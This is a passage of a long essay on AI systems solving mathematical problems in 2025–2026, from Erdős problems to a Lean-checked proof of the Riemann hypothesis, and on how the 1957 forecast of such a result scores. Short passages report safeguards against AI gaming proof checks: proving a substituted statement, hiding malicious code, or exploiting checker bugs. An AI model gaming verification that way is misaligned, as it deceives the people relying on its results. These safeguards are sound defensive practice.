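Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, had taken the first step by considering the case a = b, where a² + 1 must be divisible by the square of a prime. It is divisible by 5² only when a leaves a remainder of 7 or 18 when divided by 25, which is true of 8% of all numbers. Other primes, beginning with 13, add about 2.5%, so a qualifying set can contain at most about 10.5% of the numbers.

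Sawhney asked GPT-5 Pro to improve on this, using a suggestion by another contributor, Stijn Cambie. After 21 minutes it replied with the missing idea that a single unusual member of the set restricts all the others. Suppose the set contains 70, which leaves remainder 20. It qualifies on its own, since 70² + 1 = 4901 = 13² × 29. But 7 × 70 + 1 = 491 is prime, so 7 can't be in the same set. The number 32 can stay, because 32 × 70 + 1 = 2241 is a multiple of 9.

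More generally, suppose b has a remainder other than 7 or 18. If a has remainder 7 or 18, then ab + 1 is never a multiple of 25, so the square of some other prime must divide it. This happens for at most about 37% of such a, which reduces the 8% to 2.9%. Adding the 2.5% with other remainders gives a limit of about 5.5%.

GPT-5 tried to bring the limit below 4% but made many errors, and Sawhney and Sellke finished the proof. If b is even, ab + 1 is odd, so 4 cannot divide it. Excluding 4, the smallest square, lowers the limit to 3.8%, which is less than the 4% that the conjectured best set achieves. Similar calculations handled odd b and sets that mix remainders 7 and 18.

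| Step | Supplied by | Limit on the size of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the case a = b | Van Doorn | 10.5% |
| Use one unusual member to restrict the rest | GPT-5 | 5.5% |
| If that member is even, rule out division by 4 | Sawhney and Sellke | 3.8% |
| Deal with the remaining cases | Sawhney and Sellke | 3.6% |

Sawhney and Sellke describe GPT-5's contribution as a key step "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics", which seems fair. Humans and the machine share the credit much as they did for SAM's lemma, although here GPT-5 supplied an idea and people completed the calculation.

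### Other results of late 2025

The case studies contain three more new results in mathematics. One concerns a more general version of the problem about shrinking regions, in which each new region can be anywhere. The aim is to travel not much further than somebody who knew all the regions in advance. Mathematicians already knew that in d dimensions no rule can guarantee travelling less than √d times as far. With GPT-5's help, Coester raised this bound to about 1.11 × √d.

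Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 the first version of an optimization paper, which proved that a certain property holds for step sizes up to 1 (in suitable units). GPT-5 correctly proved that the property holds up to 1.5. The paper's second version had already proved it up to 1.75, the best possible value. Bubeck estimates that some experts could have matched GPT-5's improvement in hours and most in a few days.

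Timothy Gowers, who had marked AlphaProof's Olympiad solutions, contributed a more cautious report. GPT-5 had once saved him one to three hours by finding the right lemma. But no language model had yet made a decisive contribution to his research, and he didn't think such models were likely to produce the main idea for solving a difficult problem.

Some proofs from this period were also checked in Lean. On problem 367, Gemini Deep Think took about ten minutes to prove an identity needed for a longer argument. A mathematician spent half an hour rewriting the proof in more elementary terms, and Alexeev used Aristotle to formalize it. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* notes that Alexeev wrote the final statement in Lean by hand, so that the AI could not succeed by proving a different one. On problem 1026, a formal proof by Aristotle prompted a series of ideas, according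 to a December 2025 thread in the Lean community's chat, *the-story-of-erdos-problem-1026*.

### Problem 728, four days into 2026

By 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price had a solution to problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Sothanaphan (2026) describes 728 in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by an AI system on its own. Barreto operated GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, which produced the proof.

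If a + b = n, then a! × b! always divides n!. The problem concerns the case where a + b exceeds n by k, and a! × b! only has to divide n! × k!. This holds for a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6, where k is 2 and 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440. It fails for a = 6, b = 4 and n = 8, where k is again 2 but 6! × 4! = 17,280 does not divide 8! × 2! = 80,640. Erdős and his co-authors asked how large k can be. The AI's proof shows that, for infinitely many n, k can be close to any chosen multiple of the logarithm of n.

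The proof takes n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The question is then whether the number of ways to choose k things from m + k divides the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. By a theorem of Ernst Kummer, the number of times a prime p divides the second number equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. For example, 3 is 11 in binary, and 11 + 11 = 110 takes two carries, so 2 divides the number of ways to choose 3 things from 6 (which is 20) exactly twice.

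The proof therefore requires an m that produces many carries in every small prime base and for which none of the next k numbers is divisible by an unusually high power of a prime. It counts the unsuitable values between M and 2M and shows that there are too few to fill the range, which proves that a suitable m exists without constructing one.

People still had to settle what the question was. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, a page in its library of formal conjectures, notes that the version on Bloom's site was trivial because it didn't require the excess to be about as large as log n. The method was also not very original, since Carl Pomerance had used similar arguments for a fixed k. After seeing the new proof, he extended his work to get similar results. However, modified versions of the AI's argument solved two more Erdős problems, 729 and 401.

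### Aletheia and the 700 problems

Later that month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported a much larger experiment in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, 2026). Aletheia attempted 700 problems marked "open" on Bloom's site. The team didn't have enough experts to read all the output, so an AI checker first narrowed it down.

The experts judged 137 of the remaining solutions fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, according to *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026), a discussion in the Lean community's chat. The team counted only 13 problems as resolved, because many of the technically correct solutions relied on a misreading that made the problem trivial. For comparison, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia scored 95.1% on a set of Olympiad-level proof problems.

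According to Quanta Magazine, Aletheia solved four of the 13 by itself, and the other nine already had solutions in the literature. Jiang and colleagues put the split at five and eight. These counts may change, because a "new" solution moves to the other group if somebody finds an older proof.

Barreto, who took part in the project, had wanted to formalize the solutions. The team decided against it because experts would have had to check that each Lean statement matched the original. Joseph Myers, the other marker of AlphaProof's Olympiad solutions, pointed out in the chat that formalization could separate the 63 from the 137, but would help much less in deciding whether any of the 63 solutions proved something interesting.

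### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research under the name First Proof. A lemma is a smaller theorem used to prove a larger one. Because these came from unfinished work, a model could not succeed just by finding a published solution. Liu reports that experts judged about five of an internal OpenAI model's proofs correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's.

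These results are much better than those on the Erdős problems, but the tests are very different. The mathematicians had proofs of their lemmas, so they knew each one was within reach, which nobody knows about an open problem. As with Olympiad problems, the existing proofs also mean that a correct answer can't count as new.

A later round of First Proof scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Jiang and colleagues report that the leading system got nine proofs right but earned full marks for exposition on only four.

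### Why the counts are not success rates

Jiang and colleagues explain why dividing 13 by 700, which gives about 2%, does not give the share of open problems that Aletheia solves. The 13 includes solutions that people had already published. The 700 problems were labeled open, but nobody had established that all of them were. The AI checker may also have rejected some correct proofs before an expert saw them. Counting only the four new solutions would fix only the first of these flaws.

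Lists of successes are even less informative. A public wiki of AI work on Erdős problems listed 57 problems under standalone AI contributions as of 30 June 2026. The entries include partial, incorrect and unverified results, and the wiki doesn't count failed attempts. The total would be much more impressive if people had tried 60 problems than if they had tried every Erdős problem many times.

A meaningful success rate requires a fixed list of problems and a record of every attempt. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) comes closer to providing both. DeepMind's formal agent proved 44 of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences (9%). It also solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it tried (2.5%), at a few hundred dollars per problem. The Erdős list contained only problems that somebody had already stated in Lean.

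In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models the same 68 problems and the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). Bloom had picked problems that looked especially hard and interesting, so this rate is a poor guide to how AI would do on the rest of his list. The result is still relevant to whether AI can discover important theorems, because he chose only problems whose solution by a human would be worthy of a high-level journal. Epoch AI reports his estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that standard.

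### The verdict at the end of 2025

By the end of 2025, language models had contributed to results that were both new and proved. For example, problem 848 had been unsolved, and its complete proof is now public. The result only partly meets the "digital computer" condition, because people supplied essential steps before and after GPT-5's idea. It meets the "discover" condition if that requires only finding the proof, but not if it also requires finding the statement, since the conjecture came from Erdős.

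The main weakness of these results is their limited importance. Bubeck and colleagues call the new results in their collection "modest in scope", and there is no evidence that a leading journal would have accepted the solution to problem 848, Coester's improved bound or that winter's formal proofs from a human author. The 1957 forecast was therefore still unfulfilled 58 years after its deadline.

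Within the next two months, a computer supplied the whole argument for problem 728, which removed one objection but not the main one, because the problem was minor and the method largely familiar. Nature's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* also describes some of the early Erdős solutions as reworking techniques from the existing literature. In the same period, Aletheia produced a whole paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention, but *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that researchers had given it the quantities to calculate, so this result also does not satisfy the forecast on the statement-and-proof reading.

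In November 2025, Gowers wrote that he doubted a language model would have the main idea for a difficult problem. His doubt was reasonable until six months later, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture.

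## Results that mathematicians call important

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls the time between the two announcements the craziest six months in the history of mathematics. Both results are important enough to count, unlike FunSearch's cap sets and the Erdős problems of the previous winter. People disagree about how much the computers did by themselves and whether an argument that nobody can follow counts as a proof.

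### The unit distance conjecture

The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Three points can give three such pairs if they form a triangle with unit sides. Seven points can give 12 if they are the corners and centre of a regular hexagon with unit sides.

For large n, a square grid is a good start. Each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, and counting neighbours counts each pair twice, so there are about 2n pairs. Erdős got more pairs from the grid by using longer steps. A step of length 5 can go 5 units along one axis, or 3 along one axis and 4 along the other, which makes 12 possible directions. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size gives those steps length 1, so there are about 6n pairs. A step of length √1105 can go in 32 directions, which gives about 16n pairs after similar shrinking. Some longer steps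 have even more directions, but they need a larger grid, because otherwise too many of them would lead off the edge. The multiple of n therefore grows without limit as n increases, but extremely slowly.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that the number of pairs is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. For any fixed exponent above 1, even 1.001, the number of pairs would then be less than n to that power once n is large enough. Refuting the conjecture required finding a fixed exponent above 1 such that, for arbitrarily large n, the number of pairs in some arrangement of n points exceeds n to that power.

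OpenAI's model did this with algebraic number theory. According to Liu, the two main ingredients were number fields and a Golod–Shafarevich argument. The points of the square grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. In this system 5 is no longer prime, since it equals (2 + i)(2 − i), and such factorizations produce the extra directions. A number field is a larger number system of the same general kind, made by adding the solutions of other equations. The numbers that play the role of whole numbers in it form a grid in many dimensions, and part of that grid can be projected onto the plane. Golod and Shafarevich showed in 1964 that some number fields can be enlarged again and again without becoming disproportionately complicated. Roughly speaking, the number of directions can then keep pace with the number of points, which is impossible with the square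 grid.

Nine mathematicians verified the argument and wrote an explanation of it. Days later, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. Liu writes that, because the method was so new, many mathematicians consider the result worthy of a journal such as the *Annals*, where Ellenberg and Gijswijt had published their theorem on cap sets. Liu is reporting opinion, not a referee's decision, but that opinion matches the checklist's test of importance almost word for word.

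People posed the problem and trained the model, but the model produced the construction, which experts had failed to find for 80 years. The result meets every condition of the proof-only reading except the deadline. It also fails the statement-and-proof reading because the statement came from Erdős, not a computer.

### The zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about the zeta function, which begins as an infinite sum:

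ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At s = 2, for example, the terms add up to about 1.645. The sum settles to a value only if the real part of s is greater than 1, but there is exactly one natural way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, for reasons mathematicians understand well. It is also zero at infinitely many points whose real part lies between 0 and 1, the first near 1/2 + 14.13i. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all these other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, so that they lie on a single vertical line.

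The zeros matter because they control how far the prime numbers stray from their average density. The standard estimate for the number of primes below a million is about 78,628, which is 130 more than the actual count of 78,498. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error at a million is at most about 550, and for larger x it can grow only slightly faster than √x.

### How models came to work in teams

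In 2025 a mathematician would usually ask one model a question and check the answer, as Sawhney did with problem 848. By the summer of 2026 the strongest systems worked for hours or days and divided the work among many agents. Liu, who helped to build several such systems, describes two designs. Rethlas drafts and checks proofs in a loop, as Aletheia does, and uses a separate agent for each task. The drafting agent keeps a record of everything it has tried, but the checking agent starts afresh each time with only the proof and its references, because models, like authors, tend to miss errors in their own arguments. Danus is organized more like a research group, with agents that share a store of verified facts and a record of which fact depends on which.

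GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof for a question about algebraic groups, while Rethlas, using GPT-5.5, found a correct one in 44 minutes. Danus took about five days to solve a combinatorics problem on which GPT-5.5 Pro had made no progress. Liu selected these examples, so they show that teamwork can help but not how often it does.

Anthropic published a more detailed account of one run in August. In Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), the starting point is a request from Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, that an unreleased version of Claude "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself:

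| Task | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Developing the key ideas | 2 |
| Contributing ideas to those two | 13 |
| Trying to develop other ideas, without success | 30 |
| Checking the arguments | 13 |
| Helping to write the first draft of the paper | 2 |

Most of Sumner's later messages were variants of "keep going". The agents wrote hundreds of short programs and tested their claims numerically against known zeros. Claude produced 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words) over the two sessions.

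Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. The Riemann hypothesis, which Claude did not prove, says that all of them do. The previous record was 41.6%, and it had hardly moved in the 37 years since Brian Conrey passed 40% in 1989. The proof combines recent work by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000.

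A small example shows the inequality that the proof relies on. Suppose some numbers add up to 6 and their squares add up to 12. At least three of the numbers must be positive. If only two were, they would add up to at least 6, and their squares would add up to at least 3² + 3² = 18, which is more than 12. In Claude's argument, roughly speaking, zeros on the line contribute positive terms and zeros off the line contribute negative ones. Knowing a sum and a sum of squares therefore gives a minimum share of zeros on the line.

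Claude then had some of its agents look for counterexamples, prove the result again from scratch, and search 54 papers to see whether anybody had already found it. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, worked through the proof, and Conrey and Dan Goldston examined the paper. Claude and another employee wrote a version of the proof that Lean accepted.

This method was never likely to prove the whole hypothesis. In Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, the number theorist James Maynard said he saw no route from the method to the real problem. Even a result of 100% would allow exceptions, just as there are infinitely many perfect squares even though their share of the whole numbers shrinks to zero.

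### Other results from July to October

Liu lists several more results from the summer, including Alpöge's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in July with the help of Claude Fable 5. The conjecture was that a polynomial map can be undone if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. The counterexample is a map in three variables that sends different points to the same place, so it can't be undone. The problem is famous, but experts care most about the two-variable case, which is still open.

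In August, Alpöge and two colleagues used Claude to construct Hadamard matrices of all 12 sizes below 2000 for which nobody had found one. These are square tables of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Later that month, Alpöge and Claude showed that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, a consistent way of describing it with complex numbers. This answered a question that Heinz Hopf had asked in 1947.

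The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and the Millennium Problem about them is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in a finite time. In September OpenAI proved that it can if an outside force acts on the fluid. In November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, using AI heavily, proved that it can without any force. Liu points out that the September result doesn't settle the unforced problem. But the official problem statement, which Charles Fefferman wrote for the Clay Mathematics Institute, requires zero force only for a proof that flows always stay smooth. A proof of breakdown may use a smooth force that dies away quickly enough. A forced example of that kind therefore answers the official question, and the unforced result is stronger than required.

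People still count OpenAI's 6 October release differently because it was so large. Liu counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, from about 4,000 problems the model attempted. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) gives 377 results, close to Liu's number of families. Williams's 706 "significant results" are probably manuscripts, because the figure is nearly twice the number of families. The release therefore contains fewer than 400 separate results. About half of the manuscripts were unverified when they appeared, and within days OpenAI withdrew three and revised fourteen.

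The outstanding result in the release was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that the zeros of the zeta function stay at least some fixed distance from the line with real part 1. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University told Quanta Magazine that it was AI's most significant achievement in mathematics up to then "by quite a margin". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from it. Number theorists also worked out how the proof goes, and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology described it as a surprising combination of well-known ideas.

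### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Alpöge's announcement of 20 November was a four-page note with an archive of Lean code. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the archive holds about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. There was no paper to read. Alpöge and Claude had drafted an ordinary-language version of more than 250,000 pages, but Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes Alpöge calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The code also proves the same statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

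The note gives only fragments of the argument, which derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for certain curves. Stepanov's method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeated roots as often as they occur. If such a polynomial vanishes ten times over at every point of some set, the set has at most ten points. In Riemann's original problem, "vanishing ten times over" has no obvious meaning. The decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, was to imitate this repeated vanishing with a long chain of theta lifts, which are ways of carrying functions from one group of symmetries to another.

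Volunteers checked the code within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof on the basis of four tests:

1. The formal statement is the right one. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
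3. The code proves that statement and not a similar-looking one. Somebody could, for example, change the definition of the zeta function so that the theorem became trivial. Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own checker accepted it, as did several others that different people had written in different programming languages. They worked on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

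Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with proofs that they can never accept a false theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he had only just written the first of them. AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and people had begun to worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving its theorem. He had not seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to.

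Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day.

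People's contribution is harder to assess. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Konstantin Kakaes judges that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. Alpöge had worked with Claude for months, and his timeline for the proof runs from 6 October to 16 November. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes Kakaes as reporting that most of OpenAI's October results, by contrast, came from a single prompt. Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and admits he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

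Under the checklist, the computer must have supplied what experts had been missing. Alpöge says it did, and his account is the main evidence. Anthropic had made its stock-market debut the day before, though Alpöge denies that this explains the timing. As an employee, he has a reason to praise the company's product, but as a mathematician he also has a strong reason to claim the best idea in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for himself. He also admits that he doesn't understand much of the proof, which makes it hard to believe that he designed it. The result probably passes, though less clearly than the unit distance disproof.

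### Masullo's draft

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months and that Vakil had meant to wait another year before posting it. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

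The Riemann result counts as new for now, because Masullo's draft reportedly has serious gaps and so is not a proof. If the problems turn out to be slips he can easily correct, the result's novelty will be doubtful, because he had shown his work to others before Alpöge finished. The unit distance disproof has no competing draft.

### Who gets the credit

In June 2026 a group of researchers published the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, which thousands of mathematicians have signed. It states that credit and responsibility belong to people and not to automated systems. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI has signed its results since the unit distance disproof as "OpenAI", while Anthropic has listed Claude as an author and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, points out that authorship combines several things, such as having the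 idea, writing the text and answering for mistakes, only some of which a language model can do.

The forecast requires a computer to discover an important theorem, but not to do so without using earlier human work. Timothy Gowers wrote that OpenAI's model used highly non-trivial mathematics by people to disprove the unit distance conjecture, but that no person deserved credit for the solution itself. That seems right, because human mathematicians also build on published work. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis relied in part on techniques that Radziwiłł and Dunn had pioneered, but this doesn't count against it any more than Wiles's reliance on other number theorists counts against his work.

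On 1 August OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, all checked in Lean. They included the first example of a non-sofic group, which is roughly a group that finite systems cannot closely approximate. Liu reports that researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas came from their own unpublished work. If they are right, experts already had those ideas and the computer did not supply them. A Lean check can't establish where the ideas came from.

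The dispute over Navier–Stokes was about priority. Alpöge and Buckmaster released rival results on forced fluid equations shortly before OpenAI announced its own on 8 September. Outside events had made them publish "far earlier than planned" (Tao 2026), though they had already spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments into acceptable form. Williams notes that OpenAI drew criticism for its treatment of Alpöge and Buckmaster. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that mathematicians had begun using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow.

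### Does a proof need a reader?

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede deny that AI has solved these problems. They distinguish two notions of proof. On the logical notion, a proof is a valid deduction, which a machine can check without understanding it. On the intelligible notion, a proof lets mathematicians see why the theorem is true and use the ideas elsewhere. Long, intricate proofs used to satisfy both notions, because nobody could write one without first understanding why it worked. AI can now produce proofs that satisfy only the logical notion. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a genuine proof must satisfy both, so they consider OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes an answer but not a solution.

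Their standard is more than a complaint about machines. They accept that a Lean proof secures certainty, and they think an inspiring argument with gaps is at least as bad as a valid one that nobody understands. After Alpöge's announcement they applied the same reasoning to the Riemann hypothesis. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, add that a proof is special because it gives you a reason to believe a theorem without taking anybody's word for it. In principle you can go through a proof yourself, but nobody can go through 17 million lines.

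One reply is that mathematicians can use a checked proof in many of the ways they use one they understand. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that hundreds of existing theorems assume the hypothesis. They no longer need that assumption, whether or not anybody understands why the hypothesis is true. People also do not have to take Alpöge's word for the proof, since anyone with enough computing power can run the checkers. De Toffoli and Duede could answer that this replaces trust in a person with trust in software. That is true, but mathematicians also trust one another whenever they rely on a theorem from outside their own field.

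Understanding can also come later, and by degrees. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three results from 20 November by how well people understand them. The best understood is a readable proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down without an outside force. The unforced Navier–Stokes result is second, because its general strategy is clear but its paper still needs to be written properly. The Riemann proof is last. Rubinstein has started to explain it in a 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, which traces the hypothesis back to 13 simpler statements but does not prove any of them outright. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects the distillation to take years.

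The philosophers' case is stronger as an argument about what mathematics is for. In September, before anyone had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution could spoil it as a source of further advances. Engineers already know well enough how their fluid simulations behave, so the problem's value lay mainly in the methods people would develop while trying to solve it. Publishing a readable paper with the Lean code may not help people learn from the solution. Torres describes an October paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one, so Lean has not checked the argument that people can read.

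The 1957 forecast, though, depends on the logical notion of proof. The definition that Newell, Shaw and Simon gave in 1958 requires valid steps but doesn't require anyone to read them. By that definition, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. For those who require an intelligible proof, the unit distance disproof can serve instead, since nine mathematicians understood it well enough to explain it.

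### The verdicts

| Result of 2026 | Did the computer supply the missing argument? | Who or what confirmed it? | Is it important? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof, May | Yes | Nine mathematicians | Yes |
| Jacobian counterexample, July | Probably | A formal proof checker | Famous, but not the case experts care about most |
| 67.2% of zeros on the line, August | Yes | Number theorists and Lean | Probably |
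| Forced Navier–Stokes breakdown, September | Yes, though people dispute the credit | Lean | Yes |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis, October | Yes | Number theorists | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Yes, on Alpöge's account | Lean and other checkers | Yes |

On the proof-only reading, several of these results meet every condition except the deadline. None clearly meets the statement-and-proof reading, because each answers a question people had already asked. Riemann stated his hypothesis 167 years ago, and OpenAI chose its October results from a list of existing problems. Liu treats noticing something and proposing a conjecture as a separate stage of research, and the systems he describes are built for solving and checking problems.

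The result on zeros comes closer. Sumner asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude instead produced a theorem nobody had requested, much as SAM did with its lemma in 1966. But Claude chose an existing question, since mathematicians had been trying for decades to raise the proportion of zeros proven to lie on the critical line.

The Riemann proof itself may contain a better candidate. Many of its 819,000 theorems and lemmas are presumably statements that Claude both thought of and proved, and mathematicians sometimes come to value a lemma more than the theorem it was meant for. Rubinstein's guide singles out one inequality, about a weighted sum over powers of primes, which together with two further estimates implies the Riemann hypothesis. At present the inequality is important only because it helps answer Riemann's question. If number theorists find that this inequality or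 another of the lemmas matters for its own sake, a computer will have discovered an important theorem in the fullest sense of the forecast.

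## When the forecast came true, and how it scores

If the 1957 forecast only required a computer to find the proof of an important statement that people had posed, it came true on 20 May 2026, when the disproof of the unit distance conjecture became public. Simon had allowed ten years, and it took 68 and a half. Statisticians' rules for grading forecasts show how badly his did compared with others that somebody could have made in 1957.

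### Dates and lags

The waiting time starts at the talk on 14 November 1957, and the lag starts at the deadline ten years later. Each result's date is the day others could first check the proof, so the date for the Riemann hypothesis is 20 November 2026, not the next day, when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof.

| Result | Public since | Conditions met, apart from the deadline, if finding the proof is enough | Waiting time (years) | Lag (years) |
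|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM's lemma | January 1967 | All except importance | 9 | None |
| Robbins conjecture | Late 1996 | All, but importance is borderline | 39 | 29 |
| FunSearch's 512-point cap | 14 December 2023 | All except importance | 66.1 | 56.1 |
| Unit distance disproof | 20 May 2026 | All | 68.5 | 58.5 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November 2026 | All, if Alpöge's account of Claude's role is right | 69.0 | 59.0 |

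Whether the forecast came true in 1996 or 2026 depends on what counts as "important". If the Robbins theorem is important enough, the date is 1996, which is the year Beeson chooses. The wait was then 39 years to the nearest year, whether it is counted to McCune's date for the discovery or to the date of the newspaper story.

The case for 2026 is stronger. Liu sorts the achievements of language models into three groups: contest problems and easy Erdős problems, small research results, and "publishable and important results". The unit distance disproof is the earliest entry in the third group. The unit distance problem was also well known before the publicity around AI. OpenAI (2026) quotes a 2005 book that calls it "possibly the best known (and simplest to explain) problem in combinatorial geometry".

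A stricter reader might accept only a problem from a famous list, such as the Millennium Problems. The first candidate would be OpenAI's result on forced Navier–Stokes flows, from 8 September 2026, and the second would be the Riemann hypothesis. This would add four to six months to the lag.

On the statement-and-proof reading, where the computer must also come up with the important statement, the forecast has not clearly come true yet. The closest candidate is Claude's theorem of August 2026 about the zeros of the zeta function, which Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct". If that theorem counts, the lag is just under 59 years; otherwise, the lag passed 59 years in November 2026 and is still growing.

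The phrase "about sixty years late" therefore rounds up a lag of 58.5 to 59 years. The waiting time, counted from the forecast, is closer to seventy years. Beeson gives the waiting time when he writes that Simon's goals took "forty years, not ten", counting from 1956, his date for the prediction, to 1996. On those dates the lag was thirty years.

### The claim that fell due in 1967

The simplest way to score the forecast is as a yes-or-no claim. It was false, because no computer had discovered and proved an important new theorem by 14 November 1967. SAM's lemma came closest.

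A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The most common one for yes-or-no claims is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a claim that failed, the penalty is

(p − 0)² = p²

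If Simon's "will" meant 90%, the penalty is 0.9² = 0.81, out of a maximum of 1. A guess of 50% would have received 0.25.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the Brier score slightly differently. They add the squared errors for both outcomes and reverse the sign so that higher is better. The 90% forecast has an error of 0.9 on "yes" and 0.9 on "no", so its squared errors total 1.62. Adding both errors doubles every forecaster's penalty, which doesn't change who does best but matters when comparing figures from different publications.

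The larger problem is that 90% is a guess. Simon and Newell gave no probability, and people say "will" both when they are certain and when they merely expect something. At 60% the penalty falls to 0.36, and at 99% it rises to 0.98. Depending on the probability assumed, the forecast can therefore look anything from slightly worse than a coin toss to almost as bad as possible.

Assuming that a forecaster meant a low number is too generous, because one who really believed 60% should have said so. The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If you believe an event has a 60% chance and report 60%, your expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If you exaggerate and report 90%, it is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. A scoring rule is proper if nobody can expect to gain by misreporting, and strictly proper, as the Brier score is, if an honest report is the only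 best choice.

Weather forecasters often compare a forecast's score with that of a reference forecast. On this scale, a perfect forecast gets 1, one that matches the reference gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative number. Against a coin toss, the 90% forecast gets (0.81 − 0.25) / (0 − 0.25), or about −2.2. Against a cautious person who had said 10%, it gets −80. These scores depend heavily on the choice of reference, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that they are generally not proper, even when the underlying scoring rule is.

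### Scoring the whole range of dates

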